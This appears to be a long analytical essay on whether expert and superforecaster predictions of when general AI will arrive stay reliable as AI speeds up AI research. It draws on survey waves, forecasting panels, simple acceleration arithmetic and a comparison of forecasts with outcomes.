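# Can Human Forecasts of General AI Be Trusted Once AI Speeds Up AI Research?

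## What a timeline forecast is and why AI-driven research may undermine it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a future AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. A forecast of when it will arrive is called a timeline. Forecasters have produced timelines by polling AI researchers, pooling the guesses of people with good records on shorter-range questions, running prediction markets, and extending trends in computing power or test scores. Their forecasts range from 2027 to the next century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a shift over five years from mid-century dates toward the near term in surveys, markets and compute-based models.

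All of these methods rely, to varying degrees, on how fast AI has improved so far. Human researchers produced that improvement, but AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. The speed of progress therefore depends in part on how good AI has already become, and an estimate based on the past speed may be of little use.

### What a forecast states

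A complete timeline forecast has an event, a probability and a year. "AGI by 2035" lacks the probability, so the forecaster could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance.

One such statement gives a single point, and several make a curve. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked each researcher for three points, each pairing a year with a probability. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and averaged the curves. The survey's most quoted year, 2047, is when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which differs slightly from the median researcher's estimate. The same curve reaches 10% by 2027.

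The forecast event is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition requires only that machines could do this work, not that anyone has adopted them.

AGI has no settled definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is a lower standard than performing every task. The forecasting site Metaculus sets four conditions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts from 80,000 Hours, calls them too strict, because they require general robotic skill, and also too loose, because a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

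Two more milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes quantitative forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as existing roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a criterion for TED-AI that one could in principle check, which is that the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

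Forecasts for these events are not directly comparable because the events differ in scope. SAR concerns one profession inside one kind of company. TED-AI covers desk work only, while HLMI also includes physical work and requires machines to cost less than human workers. A forecaster who expects robotics to lag can therefore predict TED-AI in 2028 and HLMI in 2045 without contradiction. Wording alone can also shift an answer by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the year given a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. Finally, a capability can exist in a laboratory before it changes the economy. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

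### What drives progress, and how people measure it

AI progress has five main inputs. Training compute is the computing power used to train a model. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas before a large training run. Data is what the model learns from. Research labour is the work of having ideas, coding them and interpreting the results. Algorithms are the methods used to make a model, and better ones give more capability from the same training compute.

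These inputs affect one another. Researchers combine labour and experiment compute to find better algorithms. Effective compute, which many forecasting models use to measure AI progress, is training compute multiplied by the gain from those algorithms. AI contributes to this process as labour. The AI Futures Project splits that labour into coding and research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which AI's contribution can grow: better models take on more kinds of research task, and more efficient models do more work per unit of compute on the tasks they already handle.

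Forecasters who extrapolate trends commonly use two measures. One is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. At that rate, a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours, regardless of how long the model itself runs. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the measure in 2025, and Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

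Forecasters largely have to guess which horizon corresponds to a given milestone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear which horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about the shape of the trend, and this leads them to vastly different dates.

A capabilities index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A single benchmark is no longer useful for comparing good models once they all score near the top. An index avoids this problem by putting easier and harder tests on a common scale, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this technique a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities. The research group Epoch AI publishes one such index, the ECI, and the AI company Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. On an index, "twice as fast" means gaining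 twice as many points a year, but a point gained at the top of the scale may not represent as much research ability as a point gained lower down.

### Good's argument and its present form

The idea that AI might speed up its own development is older than nearly all of these forecasts. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The process is now called recursive self-improvement.

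Good also predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that logs AI predictions, now lists that prediction as a failure. The miss doesn't undermine the mechanism, but it shows how little use the mechanism is for predicting timing, since nothing in the argument determines when the first such machine gets built.

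Good's loop starts once a machine beats people at everything, machine design included. The present worry starts earlier, with AI that does only some of the research:

1. Timeline forecasts lean on past rates of AI progress.
2. Human labour produced those rates.
3. AI now supplies part of that labour, and the part is growing.
4. So the rate of progress from here on depends on how capable AI becomes, which is the very quantity under forecast.

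Most forecasts do rely on past rates of progress. METR's simple extrapolation assumed that time horizons grow exponentially over calendar time, and the AI Futures Project objects that this leaves out automated research and any change in the growth of human labour or compute. The AI Futures Project's own model includes the feedback from automated research, as did a few earlier models. It is less clear whether survey answers account for it. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but this doesn't specify how much research machines would do, and nobody knows how much the respondents had in mind.

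Past progress depended on a great deal of hardware as well as human labour. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much less progress the past decade would have seen with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have hurt progress most, and that halving researcher effort would have been among the least harmful changes. If they are right, machine labour adds less than the argument suggests. Their answers may be unreliable, though, because surprisingly many chose exactly 0% or exactly 100%, and Grace and colleagues think some people misread the question.

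The best documented step is that AI now does part of the work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, cites Anthropic's May 2026 report that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. That figure does not measure how much AI contributes to progress. METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, and guesses that most of the increase comes from AI.

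None of this implies a runaway. A pace can depend on AI without snowballing, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a formula for the difference:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that boost that remains after review, experiments and integration into the next model, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. Forecasters can't tell from speed alone whether a laboratory is above or below 1, because money and chips can produce fast progress even when the number is below 1, and a process that has only just passed 1 looks like ordinary acceleration.

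### Three conclusions that people run together

Critics of timelines draw several conclusions from this argument, often in one breath, and each needs its own evidence.

Human forecasts will put general AI too late, as some claim, if AI progress speeds up further AI progress and nothing else slows down. But other inputs may well slow down, and the AI Futures Project names chip production, investment, recruiting and energy as limits that could slow progress while automation speeds it up. If these effects roughly cancelled out, a straight extrapolation could turn out right by luck.

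A more modest criticism, and an easier one to defend, is that the error ranges are too narrow. A forecaster who doesn't know how strong the feedback is should spread probability over more years than one who treats the pace as fixed, even if both have the same median date. A model that includes the feedback can still produce too narrow a range. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of that size below 4%.

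Another objection is that outsiders lack the information to forecast at all. Sarma and colleagues observe that the laboratories hold the most informative evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research (internal productivity metrics, logs of code changes, and analyses of the research pipeline). Even when METR gained access to Anthropic, the company redacted the most useful evidence from the published report, according to Salvaggio. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that he had private information pointing toward shorter timelines, which readers could not evaluate. If the problem is access to information rather than human ability, a person inside a laboratory might forecast well where an AI outside it could not.

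These problems need different remedies. Moving a forecast earlier does not fix a range that is too narrow, and no adjustment makes up for data the forecaster has never seen.

### How feedback changes the arithmetic

Suppose that AGI, on some fixed definition, is 10 years of progress away at the old pace. If the pace stays constant, AGI takes 10 years. Now let the pace start at the old level and double every $D$ years. Adding up the progress made by year $t$ and setting the total equal to the distance $N$ gives

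$$t = D \log_2\left(1 + \frac{N \ln 2}{D}\right).$$

The table applies this to distances of 10 and 20 years at the old pace. It also includes two cases in which the pace stops doubling once it reaches twice its old level.

| Pace of progress | Years to AGI, distance 10 | Years to AGI, distance 20 | Cost of doubling the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 20 | 10 years |
| Doubles every two years | 4.3 | 6.0 | 1.7 years |
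| Doubles every year | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 years |
| Doubles every two years, up to twice the old pace | 5.6 | 10.6 | 5 years |
| Doubles every year, up to twice the old pace | 5.3 | 10.3 | 5 years |

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is 10 years of progress away at today's pace, when it is really 20. If the pace stays constant, the forecast is wrong by a decade. If the pace doubles every year, it is wrong by about eleven months. Doubling the distance can never add more than one doubling time, however far away AGI is. Much of the dispute over timelines is about distance, specifically whether current methods lack something essential, and how much. Under unchecked feedback, that dispute changes the date by a year or two, while whether the pace compounds at all changes it by somewhere between six and sixteen years.

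One exception is the view, described by Sarma and colleagues, that today's systems fall short of AGI and also cannot invent the architectures needed to reach it. On that view, faster machines would not shorten the wait for those architectures, because a person would have to come up with them.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains a fuller model with the same shape. It covers the progress from an automated coder to TED-AI. Over that span, research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute, and compute grows too. The first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. An observer at the midpoint who extrapolated from the average pace so far would expect another 15 months, overestimating by about a year.

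All of this assumes that the pace keeps doubling. If it stops rising at twice the old pace, distance matters again. Each additional year of distance, measured at the old pace, then adds half a calendar year, while how quickly the pace reaches its ceiling makes a difference of only about three months. A ceiling at ten times the old pace would make little difference. With 20 years of distance and yearly doubling, AGI would take 4.0 years instead of 3.9. The height of the ceiling therefore most needs an estimate, but few forecasts state one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that came close to providing one. Participants estimated how likely AI was to compress six years of progress, as much as occurred from 2018 to 2024, into two, a threefold pace. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate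 short-range forecasts, gave 8%.

People who expect a low ceiling point to the things that machine labour doesn't replace. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a laboratory that gained a million AI researchers but no chips would leave many of them waiting to run experiments. Fresh training data may run short. Someone also has to tell a real improvement from one that merely scores well. AI has improved most where a computer can check the answer, and Salvaggio argues that such gains don't show progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would need. People may be needed even longer to choose which questions to ask and when to abandon an approach. Sarma and colleagues call this the "persistent bottleneck" position, and on some versions of it a decade or more could separate fully automated research from superintelligence. Its critics answer that highly capable systems would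 find ways around many of the bottlenecks.

### What it would mean to trust a forecast

In the strict sense, a trustworthy forecaster is calibrated, so events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking this takes many settled predictions. AGI will arrive at most once, so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, there are no settled forecasts of it to score. Forecasters have records on nearer questions, but skill at predicting next year's benchmark results may not carry over to a long-range question with a vaguely defined target.

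Forecasts can be trusted in a weaker sense if they err in a known direction. 80,000 Hours judges that AI researchers have tended to predict advances too late and company leaders too early. In 2022, for example, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. In 2023, when AI could arguably already do it, they said 2025. If the bias were steady, a reader could correct for it. But AI-driven research would make that correction unreliable, because an adjustment based on years when people did nearly all the research would be too small once machines did much of it.

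A forecast can also be good enough for a decision even when its date is badly wrong. Sarma and colleagues want planners to use timelines the way defence planners use a war they think unlikely, as a scenario to prepare for, with agreed signs that would trigger a change of plan. If a government needs five years to build the means to test advanced AI, and arrival within four years is a serious possibility, it should start now. It hardly matters whether the best single guess is six years or ten. The same forecast is much less useful for deciding whether to spend an emergency budget this year or three years from now, because the strength of the feedback could easily move the arrival date by three years in either direction.

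## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

People were asking experts to predict when AI would arrive long before 2016. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared past AI predictions by experts with those by non-experts. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* gives the finding as critics usually repeat it: over the long term, the experts were no more accurate than the public. Expertise made little visible difference in the comparison, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so nobody could yet tell whether the experts' predictions for later dates were wrong. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, then polled experts directly. Their median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by some time around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

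### Who answered, and what they said

Most of the evidence since then comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research project AI Impacts. Katja Grace has led all four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents for the four waves. The first two waves went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 Grace and colleagues widened this to six publication venues, which made no notable difference to the opinions they collected.

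About 20,000 researchers received the 2023 invitation and 15% took part. That response rate is ordinary for a large expert survey, but the people who answer may still differ from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many colleagues reacted the same way, the sample would lean toward people who take very powerful AI seriously, and perhaps toward earlier dates. The mix of countries also matters, because respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone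 else.

In 2016, surveyed AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* put the date at 2059, revised to 2060 after data cleaning. A survey fourteen months after the 2022 one, following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, put it at 2047.

The 13-year shift is hard to trace to anything specific. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 particular tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model without help. They had asked about 32 of these the year before. The forecast date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and on average it moved one year earlier. Yet the forecast for all human work moved earlier by more than a decade. Respondents may have changed their minds about how much remains once machines can do the listed tasks,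 or they may just as easily have been reacting to a remarkable year. The year by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

AI Impacts ran the fourth wave in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, with "sooner than we thought" in the title. The 21-month delay matters a lot because AI is changing so fast that none of today's leading models existed when the respondents answered.

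Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The questions were worded differently, so the results only suggest that support for slowing down has grown. They also don't show when researchers expect HLMI, since someone could favour slowing down whether they expect it in 2030 or in 2060.

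### How the wording moves the date

The gap between 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations is odd, because the occupations question, on full automation of labour (FAOL), sets the same standard as HLMI. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every job. Yet respondents put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

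Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they list several possible reasons. Before answering the occupations question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing an actual surgeon may make automation seem further off. These respondents were also not told to assume that science continues without disruption. Some may have imagined companies replacing their staff, although the question concerns only whether machines could do the work.

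Whether the survey asks for years or probabilities also has a large effect on the answers. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half were given fixed years and supplied the probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The well-known 2047 estimate therefore combines a forecast of roughly 2040 with one of roughly 2057.

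These effects are as large as the disputed effect of AI speeding up AI research. If the pace of research doubled every year or two, AGI could arrive six to sixteen years earlier, while whether the question asks for years or probabilities shifts the HLMI forecast by 17 years. So even if every respondent had carefully allowed for AI-driven research, nobody could tell from their dates.

Comparisons between waves are more reliable because the wording stayed nearly the same. In 2023, even the version of the question that tends to produce later forecasts gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from both versions combined in 2022. Researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, but how soon they expect it is much less clear.

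### From answers to a single curve

The forecast date also depends on how analysts process the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, using different methods to fit a curve to each respondent's three points and to average the curves.

The curve fitting is crude but mostly harmless. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through three points. Where the fit is bad, the original method tends to match two points closely and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. In one case, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, an error of a factor of 777 in odds. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with a flexible curve that passes through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

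The choice of average matters more. For each year, Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities. A minority gave very high probabilities for the early years, which raised the mean. Among people who gave a probability for HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. These respondents raised the early part of the published curve, including the 10% chance by 2027. In the later years, people who think HLMI may never come lower the mean. Adamczewski uses the median instead, which gives a steeper curve, but has very low confidence that this is an improvement.

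Adamczewski also merges the tasks question with the occupations question, arguing that they are about nearly the same thing and that the press has mostly reported the earlier of the two forecasts.

| Version of the 2023 forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations (FAOL), original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
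| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun gives 2110 for the midpoint of FAOL, where Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

The same survey responses can therefore yield a headline year of 2047 or 2073. Instead of a single year, Adamczewski suggests reporting that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. Even this summary hides how much they disagree. A quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it a chance above 60%. Answers about occupations are even more divided. For the years 2080 to 2100, one large group of answers is near 0% and another is near 100%, so few respondents hold the view expressed by a combined forecast of around 50%.

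### How much feedback respondents expected

The survey's questions about AI speeding up research concern what happens after HLMI. In one, respondents assess a version of the intelligence-explosion argument, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and, within five years, technology is advancing more than ten times as fast. The median respondent gave the argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

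Two companion questions drew similar answers. The median respondent saw a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI becoming vastly better than humans at every profession, the 2023 figures were 10% and 60% over the same periods. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent doesn't expect an intelligence explosion but takes the possibility seriously. These answers hardly changed over seven years, while the expected date of HLMI moved by 14 years.

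There is only indirect evidence of what respondents assumed about the period before HLMI, when machines do only part of the research. Most said that their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first, but it is unknown whether their forecasts assumed this acceleration would continue.

The order in which respondents expected AI to learn different tasks suggests that many did not expect it to help much with AI research. They thought AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in about 19 years, around 2042, only five years before HLMI. When asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated, they most often chose one in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Someone who expects AI research to be nearly the last thing AI learns has no reason to shorten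 a timeline because of it, since the help would come when the work was almost done. In practice, coding, a large part of AI research, was among the first kinds of skilled work that AI took over. A timeline based on the opposite order is therefore too late, whatever the respondent thinks about an intelligence explosion.

The inference has a weakness because different people answered the different questions, so no respondent stated the five-year gap between the two averaged dates. The gap could also mean the opposite, that respondents expected everything else to follow quickly once machines could do research.

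### The mathematics forecast

Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to be able to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, around 2050. This was the latest date they gave for any of the 39 tasks. At the time of the survey, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The task would count as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

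Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median estimate in the December 2024 wave was about 2054. This appears to be four years later than the earlier figure of 27 years implied, but the difference may mean nothing, because that figure comes from an averaged curve and Todd reports a median. There is still no sign that researchers had moved their estimates earlier.

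On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem that asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day.

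Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end, so one could argue that a person and a machine solved it together. Navier–Stokes is a clearer case because AI agents found the proof, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's own unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Under any plausible division of the credit, a forecast date in the 2050s would still be too late.

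How badly this reflects on the respondents depends on their whole forecast, not only its midpoint. Someone who gives an event even odds of happening within 30 years, with the same chance each year, gives it about a 4% chance of happening in the first 21 months. A list of 39 tasks will produce a few surprises by luck alone. It is more damaging that this surprise came from the very end of the list.

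Other forecasters did better, but still not well enough. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%, and calls that estimate "woefully off". In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did predict such a result, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed the prediction as "pure fantasy".

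The order of events is evidence against the idea that AI-driven research has already made human forecasts fail. With a general speed-up, AI would have managed the tasks early but in roughly the expected order. Respondents thought AI would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home ten years before it could solve a Millennium problem, but it still can't do the wiring. They misjudged which tasks are hard for AI, and a faster pace alone does not produce that mistake. Todd's explanation of the 7% partly involves a similar misjudgment, since Todd had expected a wider gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having new ideas.

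The pace of progress did play some part in the error. Todd notes that in early 2025, just after the survey, it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, and it did. Feedback may also work unevenly, helping most in subjects like mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But the mathematics item is much better evidence that AI researchers can predict dates decades too late than that feedback caused the error.

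### Why ask researchers at all

Grace and colleagues caution in their 2023 paper that their respondents, though experts in AI, have no unusual skill at forecasting, that subject experts have often forecast poorly, and that the large framing effects are a reason to doubt even the averaged answers. They offer the results as "one important piece of the puzzle".

Grace and colleagues defend the surveys on the grounds that somebody has to guess, and that researchers know the technology and have watched it develop. They add that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. Averaging works if the errors point in different directions, but it doesn't remove an error that most respondents share. They could easily share the assumption that people will still do the research, at human speed. Surveying six conferences instead of two would not correct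 this, because everyone who publishes at them learned how fast AI moves from the same history. Grace and colleagues want the answers read alongside hardware trends, measures of AI capability, economic analyses and the judgement of skilled forecasters.

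## Expert panels and superforecasters scored against results

Most of the dates that Grace and colleagues collected are decades away, so hardly any can be scored yet. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, started a panel that mixes long-range questions with ones that can be scored within months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the design. The institute plans to survey the same people every month for at least three years and ties part of their pay to their accuracy.

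At launch the panel had 339 experts, chosen because governments would be likely to consult them. They were computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The panel also had about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a yearly forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The tournament was about geopolitics, so the title is weak evidence that someone understands AI.

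On most questions, each person gives a middle estimate, a value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a value they think it has a 75% chance of falling below. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about half of all outcomes should fall between the outer two values. The institute pays forecasters using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which they earn the most, on average, by reporting what they believe. This works only for questions that settle soon, not for forecasts about 2050, because the institute can't calculate the payment until the outcome is known.

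The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The four kinds of expert gave much the same answers, which is surprising because people often describe economists as sceptics and company staff as believers.

### The panel's date for AGI

The panel first gave dates for AGI in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, a median year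 of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

If AGI does come this century, the experts give it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it comes this century gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This moves the date of an even chance from about 2050 to the late 2050s, though the calculation is rough because it combines medians from different answers.

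The panel's date is late for a definition that leaves out physical work and allows a fivefold cost. AI researchers in 2023 gave an earlier date, 2047, for the harder standard of high-level machine intelligence, and the panel answered after more than two further years of fast progress. Part of the reason may be that the institute counts AGI as having arrived only when more than half of the panellists agree that it has. A panellist who expects AGI by a certain date, but expects the others to be slow to admit it, should give a later date.

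The institute misreported the answers to an earlier question of this type. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one, in which AI can compete with or surpass the best human minds. titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" when the time came. In titotal's example, a person who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, but thinks a fair number of panellists would pick "rapid" even if it hadn't happened, should answer about 35%.

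The institute corrected the wording in three places to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a panel vote at least produces something to score. It added that each of its main findings also rests on several other pieces of evidence, and titotal accepts this. But at least one superforecaster admitted to having answered the simpler question by mistake, and others probably did the same, so the 23% mixes answers to two different questions.

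In the eighth wave, panellists also forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

These answers are an odd combination. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling every seven months, which is the long-run pace of METR's 50% horizon. At that pace, the horizon would pass eight hours around September 2027. For it to reach eight hours only in 2030, growth would have to slow to about one doubling every three years almost immediately after the period the experts had just forecast. Some of them may have had a reason to expect this, such as a shortage of power or chips, but it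 looks more like a habit of trusting a trend for a few months and then assuming it will fade.

### Short-range forecasts and what happened

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed its forecasts in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table compares the panel's median forecasts with the results. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) consists of difficult programming problems.

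| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score by end of 2025 | Experts 31%, superforecasters similar, public 27% | 40% at end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, by end of 2027 | Experts 55%, superforecasters similar, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, by end of 2030 | Experts 75%, superforecasters similar, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%, around the end of 2025 |
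| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is the clearest failure, although it began as a mild one. For the end of 2025, the typical expert's middle range ran from 23% to 41%, so the actual 40% fell just inside it. For the end of 2030 the range ran from 52% to 93%, and models had gone past the top of it by September 2026, more than four years early. Todd had forecast 32% for the first of these dates and 97% for 2030, which was more optimistic than most and still too slow. (Todd gives the first date as the end of 2026, but the panel's question closed on 1 January 2026.)

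The programming result looks just as bad but is based on very few problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A commenter on the post noted that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems on a set of that size. The problems also change from quarter to quarter. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, as the Forecasting Research Institute itself says, but a benchmark this small can't show how many years off they were.

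Three days before the panel's survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark and published the resulting time horizon. The result was already close to a forecast for the end of December. Todd had predicted a time horizon of six hours by the end of the year, which still looked about right in October.

Forecasters may not have underestimated the growth of AI-assisted work. The institute had shown panellists a starting value of 2% of working hours, which the researchers who produced it later revised to about 4.1% for November 2024. Measured from 2%, a forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 meant that use would double. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, use grew by only about 40%. In that case, forecasters overestimated growth, and their forecast of the level was too low because the starting value was too low.

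Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. They predicted AI's effects more accurately than its capabilities, except that they underestimated revenue from AI.

Forecasters were underestimating AI progress before this panel. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists, and 38 of its 172 questions have now been resolved. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three language and mathematics benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of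 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, expecting machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did. AI seems to have been a particular blind spot, since they weren't cautious about technology in general. Across all the settled questions, a formula that just continued the current trend beat the typical individual forecaster.

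### Forecasters who expected more

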